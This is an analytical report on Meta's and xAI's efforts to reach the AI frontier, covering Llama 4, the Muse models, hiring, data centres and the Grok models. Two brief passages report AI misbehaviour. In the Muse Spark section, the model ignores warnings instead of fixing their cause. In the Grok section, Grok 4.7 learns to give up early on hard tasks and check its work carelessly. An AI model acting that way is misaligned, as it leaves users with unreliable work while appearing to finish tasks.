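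Behemoth also started with an unusual way of assigning tokens to experts. Normally each token goes to the K experts that suit it best, which can leave some experts overworked and others undertrained. Under expert-choice routing the experts pick the tokens instead. If there are T tokens and E experts, each expert takes

N = K × T / E

tokens, so the load is always even. In training, an expert may choose from a batch of more than 100,000 tokens. When the finished model writes an answer, however, it produces one token at a time, and the experts have very few to choose from. Meta reportedly switched to the normal method partway through, and the result was worse than a model trained that way from the start.

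The data reportedly also changed during the training run. Meta switched from public collections of web pages to its own web crawler, and the team struggled to clean the new material and remove duplicates. Patel and colleagues also say that the team had competing research directions and no leader who could choose between them, and that design choices went into the model without proper small-scale trials. Press reports quoted by Siegler, which rely on unnamed insiders, partly support the claim of internal disagreement. According to these reports, some staff wanted Llama 4 to keep the older design, which did not use a mixture of experts, and DeepSeek's success contributed to the decision to change it.

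### The cuts to FAIR and LeCun's departure

LeCun later told the *Financial Times* that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the Generative AI organisation. In the summer of 2025 Meta put all its AI teams under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Capacity Media counted this as the fourth major reorganisation in six months. FAIR became one of the new organisation's four parts, led by FAIR co-founder Rob Fergus. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs across its AI teams, including some at FAIR, but spared the new group building its next large models.

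Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* on 11 November that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave and start a company. In the later interview, he confirmed part of the criticism of Llama 4. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models for ...". His account goes further than Meta's original disclosure, which concerned one leaderboard, though Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions. His account doesn't support the separate allegation that Meta trained on test questions.

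LeCun also blamed the distance between research and products. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he complained that FAIR had many new ideas while the product teams chose what was safe and proven. He has a stake in the matter, because he considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence and now has a company built on a different approach. He also had little to do with the later Llama models. His complaint about caution is hard to reconcile with Behemoth, Meta's largest model, if Patel and colleagues are right that it included at least two risky design choices that Meta hadn't tested properly.

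### Which explanation fits best

Meta told investors in early 2025 that most of its capital spending supported its core business. But it had been able to run 32,000 chips for 48 days and could have done so again, so a shortage of compute probably didn't cause Llama 4's failure. A shortage might have limited the number of small trials, though there is no public evidence of this. If compute was the problem, Meta's prospects are now much better, because by July 2026 most of its new capacity was going to the new laboratory, according to SemiAnalysis.

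The timing of researchers' departures doesn't fit Llama 4's failure very well. Lample and Lacroix left in 2023, and Meta came within two points of the frontier the following year. Later departures may have done more harm. If so, hiring could repair the damage, but Meta would remain vulnerable to further resignations.

FAIR's separation from the product teams is also a doubtful explanation for Llama 4's failure, since Llama 3 succeeded under the same arrangement. The separation does help explain why FAIR's reputation is a poor guide to Meta's language models, because many of FAIR's strengths were in vision, translation and tools. The cuts to FAIR may therefore matter little for Meta's ability to catch up. They could matter more if Meta caught up with leading labs that had stopped advancing and needed ideas that nobody else had tried.

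Behemoth's problems can't account for the whole gap between Meta and the leading labs. A single bad training run would be the most encouraging explanation for Meta, since leading labs have them too. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI discovered midway through training GPT-4.5 that some of its private test code was copied from public sources, so the model had seemed to generalise when it had memorised the answers. But from Llama 3.1-405B to Maverick, Meta gained 4 points in eight and a half months, or just under 6 a year, which is close to Epoch AI's trend of 6 a year for non-reasoning models. The comparison is rough because Maverick was not meant to be the largest Llama 4 model, but it suggests that Meta kept to the old pace while reasoning models moved the frontier more than twice as fast. A successful Behemoth would probably still have trailed them.

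Llama 4 most likely failed because Meta was late to reasoning models and lacked the tests and leadership to notice bad design choices early. Hiring people who had already built reasoning models elsewhere could fix much of this, so Llama 4 is weak evidence against Meta catching up. It is stronger evidence against Meta taking the lead. OpenAI had shown almost seven months earlier that reasoning models worked, and Meta still released Llama 4 without one. If the top US labs paused, Meta would have no such example to follow.

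Some of the organisational trouble outlasted Llama 4. In *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (July 2026) described a bloated infrastructure organisation whose middle managers spent resources on over-engineered technology. They still thought that Meta's new laboratory had much of what it needed to return to the frontier.

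## Meta's superintelligence hiring and the Muse models

Zuckerberg responded to Llama 4 by hiring people who had already built what Meta lacked. In the largest deal, in June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis report (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), treats the investment as a way to recruit Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and the best people from its safety and evaluation lab. Meta spent at least another $1 billion buying out the venture fund of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who also joined Meta.

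### Who came, and who has left

By the end of June 2025, Meta had hired at least 14 researchers from competitors, most from OpenAI and a handful from Anthropic and Google. They had experience in areas where Llama 4 had fallen short. Shengjia Zhao had helped build ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Trapit Bansal had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Jack Rae had worked on pre-training for Gemini, and Joel Pobar had worked at Anthropic on running finished models efficiently. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who both worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, joined later, as did their colleague Zhiqing Sun. Meta also hired co-founder Andrew Tulloch and three other members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

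The reported pay packages ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a few exceeded $1 billion. Talent still cost Meta far less than computers. Its stake in Scale cost about a tenth of what it expects to spend on data centres and equipment in 2026 alone. Meta also used its compute to attract researchers. In a memo quoted by AIwire (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's business could support "significantly more compute than smaller labs".

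The new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, began with four parts. TBD Lab builds the large models, and the other three are a products group, an infrastructure group and FAIR, according to Capacity Media. Wang became chief AI officer and Zhao chief scientist. Wang also leads TBD Lab, so one person is clearly in charge of building the models, whereas the Llama 4 team reportedly had nobody who could choose between competing research directions.

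Tulloch, one of the best-paid employees in the industry, was leaving Meta by September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had put off his departure until the company launched its Muse assistant. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that two weeks earlier Meta had hired Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and then returned. Researchers who will move to Meta for money and compute may also leave for a better offer, so Meta has to keep paying to retain their know-how.

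The other publicly reported departures were mostly outside the model-building team. In June 2026 Meta recruited the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. Four months later it parted ways with all three founders and other members of the team. A Meta spokesperson told Gold (2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*) that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", and People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* attributes the split to different ways of working.

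Meta's infrastructure organisation has been even less stable. Meta hired three people from OpenAI's compute team in April 2026, and by July one had quit over the organisation's culture, according to Kan and colleagues. In November the organisation's head, Santosh Janardhan, told staff that he would step down and leave in early 2027. His successor, Dave Brown, joined Meta in 2026 after nearly two decades at Amazon Web Services, according to News India Times' *Meta’s Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026).

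### The Muse models and the Muse agent

Muse Spark, Muse Wonder and Muse Ember are Meta's language models, while Muse on its own is a personal agent that runs on such models and can fill in web forms, reserve tickets and manage a calendar. Meta launched the agent on 8 September 2026, after a delay. The delay is weak evidence about Meta's ability to train models, because Meta released three new versions of Muse Spark in the two months before the launch.

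Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. It is a reasoning model that accepts text and images, and in one mode it runs several agents in parallel on the same problem. It was Meta's first model without downloadable weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick.

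Kan and colleagues were less impressed, noting that the main Llama 3 models were the best open-weight models when Meta released them, whereas Muse Spark trailed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Meta had recovered from Llama 4 but had not regained its 2024 position.

Meta then released updates quickly. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, published on 9 July, promised large gains in coding and in using tools and computers. Kan and colleagues tried that version before its release and judged it about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 for general agent work. Some of their engineers found that it tended to ignore warnings instead of fixing their cause, and they did not plan to move any of their own work to it. Version 1.3, released on 2 September, was the fourth Muse Spark release in five months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62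 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which are built on larger base models, followed on 12 October. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in Meta's quarterly results, which implies that he did not consider Muse Spark a frontier model. Muse Ember, released on 9 November, is the smallest Muse language model. Meta designed it for cheap, repetitive agent work such as extracting data and completing small coding tasks.

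### What Meta has disclosed about training

Meta says it spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training system before it released Muse Spark. It changed the design of the network, the method of adjusting the parameters and the selection of data, and it claims that these changes produce much more capability from each unit of compute. Meta is the only source for the size of that gain, but Muse Spark scored 52 where its predecessor scored 18, so it is hard to doubt that there was a large improvement of some kind.

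The company also describes its models as steps on a "scaling ladder", in which a developer trains progressively larger models and checks that each improves as predicted before paying for the next. This would address one reported cause of Behemoth's failure, the lack of proper small-scale trials. Muse Spark was the first step, and Muse Wonder was the next.

Meta used reinforcement learning to train Muse Image, a picture generator it released in July. During training, the model learned to write and run code to draw accurate plots. It also learned to refine its own pictures, which Meta says it had not designed the model to do. Refined pictures were better and so earned a higher reward, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI*.

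The most useful disclosure is an experiment in Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) on whether training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted each model's score on the kinds of task targeted in post-training against its average score on tasks that were not targeted. Both models improved on the unfamiliar tasks at a similar rate as they reasoned for longer. But for a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than Muse Spark 1.3's trend would predict, which Meta attributes to the larger base models.

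Meta chose both sets of tasks, and the two models may differ in more than the size of their base models. Independent scores offer a rough check, because a new version of an index contains questions that developers haven't prepared for. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index, Muse Spark 1.3 fell from 48 to 37, and the standard Muse Wonder fell from 52 to 44. Muse Wonder's smaller fall is consistent with Meta's claim that its newer models generalise better. But Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, so Meta's models probably still generalise less well than Anthropic's.

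Meta's models also vary widely in cost-efficiency. Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task on the index at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). That is more than five times the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 11 points higher. Muse Ember scores 36 at $0.14 per task, one point below Muse Spark 1.3, which costs about 17 times as much and was Meta's best model ten weeks earlier.

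Muse Ember matches Claude Haiku 5.5's score at a third of the cost per task. The two models have the same input and output prices per token, so the saving probably comes from using far fewer tokens rather than from Meta selling at a loss. Muse Ember has narrower knowledge, though, and declined to answer 64% of the questions in one factual test. Meta has learned to make a very good small model, but its large models, which matter more for moving the frontier, remain expensive for what they can do.

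### Compute that runs and compute that is planned

Meta expects capital spending of between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, about twice its forecast for 2025 (Meta, 2026). In the third quarter it invested $34.9 billion, slightly more than the $32.8 billion its operations brought in. It held $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September and can sustain this spending for years if advertising revenue does not fall. It also plans a new class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money while Zuckerberg keeps control.

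Meta plans to deploy 7 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and double that to 14 in 2027, according to an internal memo obtained by Reuters. 卜 summarised the memo on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, in *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立*. Much of this capacity will be rented. In *Meta Compute*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) counted more than 5 gigawatts of cloud and leased space that Meta had contracted in the first half of 2026.

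Far less was running in July, when Kan and colleagues described five sites that are each meant to exceed a gigawatt.

| Site or chip | Status in 2026 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, Ohio | Partly running by July; Meta trained Muse Wonder there | More than 3 gigawatts, up from about 1 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 1.5 gigawatts under construction in July | Three 400-megawatt buildings and three of 100 megawatts in the current phase |
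| Iowa | 1 gigawatt under construction in July | Leased from a data centre operator |
| El Paso and Indiana | Being built | More than 1 gigawatt each |
| Iris chip | Mass production due to start in September | Cheaper training and use of models |
| Phoebe chip | In design | Design ready for manufacture in 2028 |

Prometheus, which Meta calls "gigawatt-scale", consists of 27 data centres on six campuses. Five of the campuses are within 6 kilometres of one another, and the sixth is 75 to 80 kilometres away. These distances limit how Meta can use it. A signal between chips in the same part of a data centre takes 1 to 10 microseconds, while the speed of light in fibre means that a signal to a site 100 kilometres away takes at least 500. In ordinary pre-training, the chips work in step and must constantly combine their results, so Meta would keep such a run within one region. Reinforcement learning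 is easier to spread out because distant chips can generate attempts at tasks independently and send the results back later. The 14-gigawatt plan is therefore a better guide to how much post-training Meta could do than to the largest base model it could train.

Meta designed Iris with Broadcom, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. *Meta's Custom AI Chip Timeline Just Got More Interesting* (Curry, 2026) reports that Iris is Meta's fourth custom AI chip and that Meta intends to launch a new one about every six months. Even on schedule, Iris would have arrived too late to contribute much to Muse Wonder. The later chips are less certain. SemiAnalysis reports that some people at Meta believe Phoebe could eventually be cancelled, and that many in the chip division complain that it lacks clear structure or decision-making. Meta still depends on chips designed by Nvidia and AMD.

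Meta's research laboratory does not get all of the company's chips, because Meta also uses them to rank posts and to choose and generate advertisements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates each laboratory's compute use separately from what its parent company owns. Kan and colleagues projected that Meta as a whole would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Even when they assigned only certain well-known sites to the laboratory, they projected that its training compute would be comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through 2027. The projections rely on a model of construction schedules, which often slip, but the laboratory is still unlikely to be short of compute compared with those two companies.

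### The forecast that Meta would pass Google

Kan and colleagues cited this compute, Meta's new staff and its training data as reasons to expect the company to catch up. Meta had moved about 3,000 engineers to building reinforcement learning environments for that training data. Kan and colleagues considered Meta the only large technology company or new laboratory on course to be world class in all three areas, and argued that its rate of improvement mattered more than its position that July. According to 卜's summary, SemiAnalysis expected Meta to pass Google within six months, that is, by early January 2027.

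The forecast was based partly on low expectations for Google. Kan and colleagues thought that Google had "faded dramatically" and that its Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better on benchmarks than in real work. Passing Google was also a modest goal, since Muse Spark 1.1 was already ahead of Google's models on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-July.

By mid-October the forecast seemed to have come true early, with Muse Wonder Full three points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Two weeks later that lead disappeared on version 5 of the index, which is probably the better test. Google is level or slightly ahead on that version, with about a month left before the forecast's deadline. Whether the forecast is correct as of today depends on which version is used.

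Even in their optimistic case, Kan and colleagues did not expect Meta to match OpenAI and Anthropic before the end of 2026. On version 5, Muse Wonder Full was at least 8 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The best models had reached 62 by late November, so Meta would need a very large jump in December to catch up.

Zuckerberg was also more cautious than the forecasters, saying in July 2026 that AI agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. If that was true of the whole industry, it made Meta's task easier, because the leaders were slowing too. If it was mainly true of Meta, it weakens the claim that Meta was improving unusually fast, since Meta has built its strategy around agents. Meta's good scores on later agent tests make the second explanation doubtful, though Meta chose many of those tests itself.

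Kan and colleagues also said they would worry, and change their minds, if Meta signed a long contract to sell its compute with no right to take it back, disbanded the group building training environments, or let its top researchers leave. Tulloch's departure is a small example of researchers leaving. Meta told investors in October that its capacity lets it shift resources between training models, its core business and new products, which suggests that it has not yet committed much of that compute to outside buyers.

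### How much know-how the money bought

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives the best measure of the first year. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the score of Meta's best released model rose 22 points, from 132 to 154, while the frontier rose 13, leaving Meta four points behind. If the leaders had stopped then, Meta could have caught up in a little over two months at the same rate. Very few companies could have afforded this progress, which Meta made with a research team it had largely assembled within the year.

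All 22 points, however, were progress that other laboratories had already made, and Meta had hired some of the people who made it. Those people could tell their new colleagues which approaches worked and which did not. That is most of the know-how needed to reproduce a model the leaders built a few months earlier, and Meta seems to have acquired it in about a year. There is much less evidence that Meta also acquired the ability to find the next improvement. Muse Wonder's better results on unfamiliar tasks are some evidence of that ability, but they came from a larger base model, which is the kind of improvement that money buys most directly.

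The knowledge Meta gains by hiring also goes out of date. A researcher who left OpenAI in June 2025 knows what OpenAI had tried by then, and Meta has to hire again to learn what came after. If the top labs paused, the knowledge Meta already has would stop going out of date, and researchers who wanted to keep training larger models might leave for a lab that still could. But once Meta had learned what those researchers knew, the paused labs would have no newer discoveries for it to gain by hiring.

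## xAI's Colossus data centres and the Grok models

While Meta tried to catch up mainly by hiring people who had already built frontier models, xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, put more effort into building data centres quickly. By early November 2026, its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, was the biggest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI figures in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). The Grok models have done less well. Grok 4 briefly led the Artificial Analysis index in summer 2025, but no later Grok model seems to have led it.

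### How xAI built Colossus so fast

A large data centre needs a building, a power supply and many chips, and a shortage of any of them can delay it for years. xAI found ways to save time on all three. In spring 2024 it moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis with 785,000 square feet of floor space. It generated its own electricity with mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid to supply enough. It also bought its AI chips from one supplier, Nvidia, whose chips, servers and network equipment already work together.

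*Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) repeats xAI's account that it finished Colossus in 122 days, after hearing that a conventional schedule would take 24 months. xAI had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online by 2 September 2024, and doubled the number of chips to 200,000 in another 92 days.

Batteries help keep the power steady because they can respond to swings in demand faster than gas turbines can. Chips that train one model together also pause together to exchange results, so their demand for electricity can swing by many megawatts within seconds. Satellite images from July 2026 showed 720 Megapacks, container-sized batteries made by Musk's car company Tesla. ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* reports a later count of 1,377 at Colossus 2.

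xAI bought the Colossus 2 site in March 2025 and opened it in January 2026, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026). Musk spoke of a gigawatt at the launch, but satellite images showed enough cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts. The second site therefore took about ten months and opened at roughly a third of its advertised size, which is still fast but a long way from 122 days. It has since spread across the state line into Southaven, Mississippi.

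### Turbines, permits and a lawsuit

The turbines saved time but led to legal disputes. xAI at first used an exemption in the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, to run up to 35 turbines for a year without a permit. In 2025 regulators approved 15 turbines until 2027. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, then sued over the gas plant in Southaven. It says that xAI illegally installed and runs 57 turbines there, and that the plant emits large amounts of pollutants, including nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde. A court rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to block the suit, and xAI failed to get it dismissed, according to ServerNews. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

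Mississippi's environmental regulator has been more accommodating. In March 2026 xAI got a permit for a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant of 41 turbines. Heffernan reports that an order agreed in July requires the company to remove all 69 temporary turbines in Southaven by July 2027. In October the regulator also alleged that construction had begun at three sites before a stormwater permit covered them. It sought about $6.1 million in penalties, which is about 0.01% of the nearly $49 billion that Epoch AI estimates the company's two main sites cost.

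The lawsuit could matter more, because Colossus 2 is already short of power. Its 89 turbines could produce about 2.5 gigawatts, but environmental rules allow only 1.24, ServerNews reports. Even with another 1.2 gigawatts from the grid, the site would be about 300 megawatts short of what it needs at its full planned size. Batteries can cover short peaks in demand but not a permanent shortage. If a court shut down turbines before the permanent plant was ready, xAI might not be able to run all the chips it had installed.

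### How many chips Colossus 2 has

On 25 September 2026, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 had 550,000 chips, made up of 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 newer GB300s. Both belong to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. He expected another 220,000 GB300s the following week, 220,000 more in November and, "if we get lucky", a final 220,000 by late December. Asianet Newsable reported Musk's explanation that the numbers are all multiples of 110,000 because that is how many fibre-optic cables fit into a central network switch.

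The plan would add three new batches totalling 660,000 chips to the 550,000 already there, bringing the year-end total to about 1.21 million, as the German site Hardwareluxx correctly worked out. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, and 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026) both mistakenly gave 660,000 as the year-end target.

Tesla Mag's *Un stand de tir et un entrepôt de Spam* summarises a 31 October post in which Musk described most of the buildings one by one. Together, his numbers and ServerNews' figure for the first building, Macrohard, closely match the September plan.

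| Building | Chips, mostly by Musk's account | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | 330,000 | Not stated | Probably running in September |
| Macrohardrr | 220,000 | Training | Probably running in September |
| Minihard | 220,000 | Training | Probably the batch due in early October |
| Gun Range, a former police shooting range | 220,000 | Training | Due in late November |
| Spam, a former canned-meat warehouse | About 200,000 | Serving users | Due in December |

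The October batch probably arrived, since Musk gave no future date for Minihard in that post. There is no comparable evidence for the November batch at Gun Range. ServerNews noted that buildings had gone up quickly at Gun Range and Spam but might not contain any chips yet. The December batch is not yet due. SpaceX had published no documents about Gun Range or Spam by the end of October, so the dates for those sites come from Musk's posts.

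Epoch AI's figures are lower than Musk's. Its data of 16 September, which Heffernan cites, put the power for Colossus 2's computers at about 946 megawatts. Its early November figure for the site was 1.11 million H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so that is equivalent to about 440,000 Blackwells. The September data showed about 670,000 chips at the two sites together, and subtracting the 230,000 that Musk counts at Colossus 1 also leaves about 440,000.

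Musk's 550,000 may include chips that xAI had installed but not yet switched on. In its quarterly report, SpaceX put its AI capacity at 1.4 gigawatts on 30 June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier (Heffernan, *SpaceX*, 2026). The company calculates this figure by multiplying the number of installed chips by the power each draws. Subtracting about 0.3 gigawatts for Colossus 1 leaves 1.1 gigawatts, or 2 kilowatts for each of 550,000 chips, which is realistic for a Blackwell chip and its share of the server. Epoch AI may also leave out some buildings that Musk includes, or may not yet have counted the newest ones.

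Even the site's rank is uncertain. Heffernan also cites a figure from Epoch AI's database of 1,632 megawatts of live computing power at Meta's Hyperion site in October, which would make Hyperion larger. But xAI has several hundred thousand modern chips on any of these estimates.

### Why Colossus 1 suited Anthropic better than Grok

SpaceX leases all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which uses it mainly to answer customers' requests. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains why xAI might have given up a site it built to train Grok. xAI installed whatever chips Nvidia could deliver at the time, so Colossus 1 has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and, by Musk's count, 30,000 GB200s. The chips in a pre-training run work in step, which means the fast ones wait for the slow ones. The mix matters much less when the chips answer separate requests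 from users.

According to a report by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset, cited by Tom's Hardware, xAI got only 11% of the cluster's theoretical computing power, while Meta and Google typically get 40% or more. At 11%, 220,000 chips do as much useful work as about 60,000 chips at 40%. xAI does not appear to have confirmed the estimate.

The mix of chips can't explain most of that loss. If a GB200 works 2.5 times as fast as the older chips and every chip gets an equal share of the work, the 30,000 GB200s are idle most of the time. The cluster then performs like 230,000 H100s instead of 275,000, a loss of 16%. xAI could have avoided this loss by training on the 200,000 older chips alone, since the H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory.

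SpaceX also had trouble with network delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. As with Meta's widely separated sites, the distance would make it hard to use Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 for a single training run, but it wouldn't slow a run that stayed inside Colossus 1.

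The most likely remaining causes are the site's ageing network equipment, which Constantin also mentions, and xAI's software. xAI may also not have had enough well-planned work for the chips. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the company used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025. That figure and Mirae Asset's 11% could both be right, because a busy chip can still do far less arithmetic than it is capable of.

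Colossus 2 should avoid some of these problems, since it has only Blackwell chips and most of its buildings have networks designed for training. The software and the choice of experiments still depend on xAI's staff.

### What the compute produced

xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus 1 and released it in February 2025, followed by Grok 4 in July. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025. That is about ten times the estimate for Meta's Behemoth, and unlike Behemoth, Grok 4 worked well enough to lead the Artificial Analysis index. A company with a very large computer and less than three years of experience could thus reach the top of at least one ranking.

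The estimate also gives a rough check on how much of Colossus 1 xAI used. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. If the site had 100,000 H100s for three months from September 2024 and 200,000 for the next seven, it could have done about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the release of Grok 4. The model's training accounts for 11% of that. This matches Mirae Asset's figure exactly, though partly by luck. xAI didn't necessarily waste the rest, because every developer also needs chips for small trials, failed runs and customers.

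xAI then fell well behind. On the scale that Artificial Analysis was using in August 2026, Grok 4.3 scored 38, while the leading model scored 63. Grok 4.5 closed most of that gap in July. It used a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the one that was handling most of Grok's work on the social network X, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). It was also the first model that xAI trained with Cursor, a maker of coding software that SpaceX had agreed to buy, as Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reports.

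Grok 4.6 gained another 5 points just over a month later and came within 2 points of the top. On a private test of long office tasks, it finished in about 53 steps on average, compared with 103 for Claude Opus 5, and read a quarter as much text. Artificial Analysis put its cost at $0.84 per task on the main index. Grok 4.6 is the best evidence that xAI can catch up, because it did well on several different kinds of test.

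Grok 4.7 was a disappointment. Musk had announced it for 12 September but postponed it. 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) gives the probable reason. In reinforcement learning, developers often reduce the reward for long answers so that the model won't waste computation. xAI apparently set this penalty too high, so the model learned to give up too early on hard tasks and to check its work carelessly. Developers avoid this kind of mistake with good small-scale tests and people who have seen the problem before, rather than with more chips.

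The effects may still have been visible in late November. Grok 4.7 ranked 29th for building web pages and other user interfaces on Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives it a score of 1639, against 1822 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. That gap means voters would prefer Grok's answer to Claude's about one time in four. Grok 4.7 was level with a small model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. No Grok model was in the top ten of Arena's overall ranking, where Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth. Arena measures which answers people like, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well a model carries out long tasks alone.

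The next model, Grok 4.8, has 2.5 trillion parameters. On 14 September Musk said that it would finish pre-training that week and start reinforcement learning. On 10 November it was in reinforcement learning, and he wrote that its test results were "starting to climb". He planned to give the model to a limited group of users that week. He blamed part of the delay on replacing two widely used software packages, JAX and SGLang, with xAI's own code for reinforcement learning and for running the model. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quotes him as saying that the work "took some extra time". Grok 5, the next major version, had been promised but not released.

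### The founders leave and SpaceX takes over

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Around that time, Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang left xAI, leaving only two of its 11 co-founders, according to a short summary by the financial news service AllMind. Musk said he was rebuilding the laboratory from the ground up, and executives from SpaceX and Tesla assessed its staff.

Grok was particularly weak at coding. Staff worried that its training data was inadequate, and Musk said that "Grok is currently behind in coding", as quoted in Futurism's *Back to One*. Some xAI employees programmed with Claude instead of Grok, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026). Musk hired two senior people from Cursor before SpaceX agreed to buy the company.

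It is unclear how much the departures hurt xAI. The company got its best result in a year with Grok 4.6, months after most of the founders had left, so it didn't need them to get close to the frontier. But Grok 4.6 may have depended on work that began before they left, and xAI had Cursor's help with it. The later trouble with Grok 4.7 could be because xAI lost people who knew how to tune reinforcement learning, though there is no direct evidence of that.

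SpaceX has also brought in its own engineers. Musk credits staff from Starlink, its satellite internet service, with part of the new training software. They know how to move large amounts of data reliably, which may be what xAI needs to get more out of Colossus 2, though deciding which experiments to run is a different skill.

By August, Musk seemed to doubt that xAI could win. He renamed a chat group of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a *New York Times* investigation described in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). He also asked engineers to justify their chip use and warned that they could be fired for wasting chips. In the same month, Grok 4.6 came close to the top of the index. He may have meant the group's new name to shame the engineers into working harder, but he also shared data with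 them showing that they trailed their competitors.

SpaceX then cut side projects. It ended its AI companions in September and disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, in November. It also moved Tesla engineers from another project to work on Grok's core abilities. These changes could help Grok by concentrating staff and chips on it. However, Musk reportedly put revenue per chip ahead of benchmark scores, and SpaceX can't rent out the chips it uses to train Grok. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company now makes more than half its money by renting out AI compute.

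### Musk's forecast of first place

In late September 2026, two weeks after he endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, Musk predicted that SpaceX would take the lead in about six months if its "second derivative", meaning how quickly its progress was speeding up, stayed strong. He added that xAI was only three years old, while Anthropic was six and OpenAI ten.

His other forecasts from 2026 are a guide to how much weight this one deserves.

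| Date | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Close the gap in coding tools by mid-year | Partly met: Grok 4.6 matched the leaders on one coding test in August |
| 28 June | A new model trained from scratch every month until the end of the year | Missed: xAI released only one new model in September and October |
| Before September | Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" | Wrong: it scored 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5 |
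| Early September | Grok 4.7 on 12 September | Missed |
| Late September | Models as good as Anthropic's Fable and GPT-6 in two to three months | Not yet met; due by late December |
| Late September | First place in about six months | Due in late March 2027 |
| 10 November | Grok 5 better than Claude Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months" | Due by early February 2027 |

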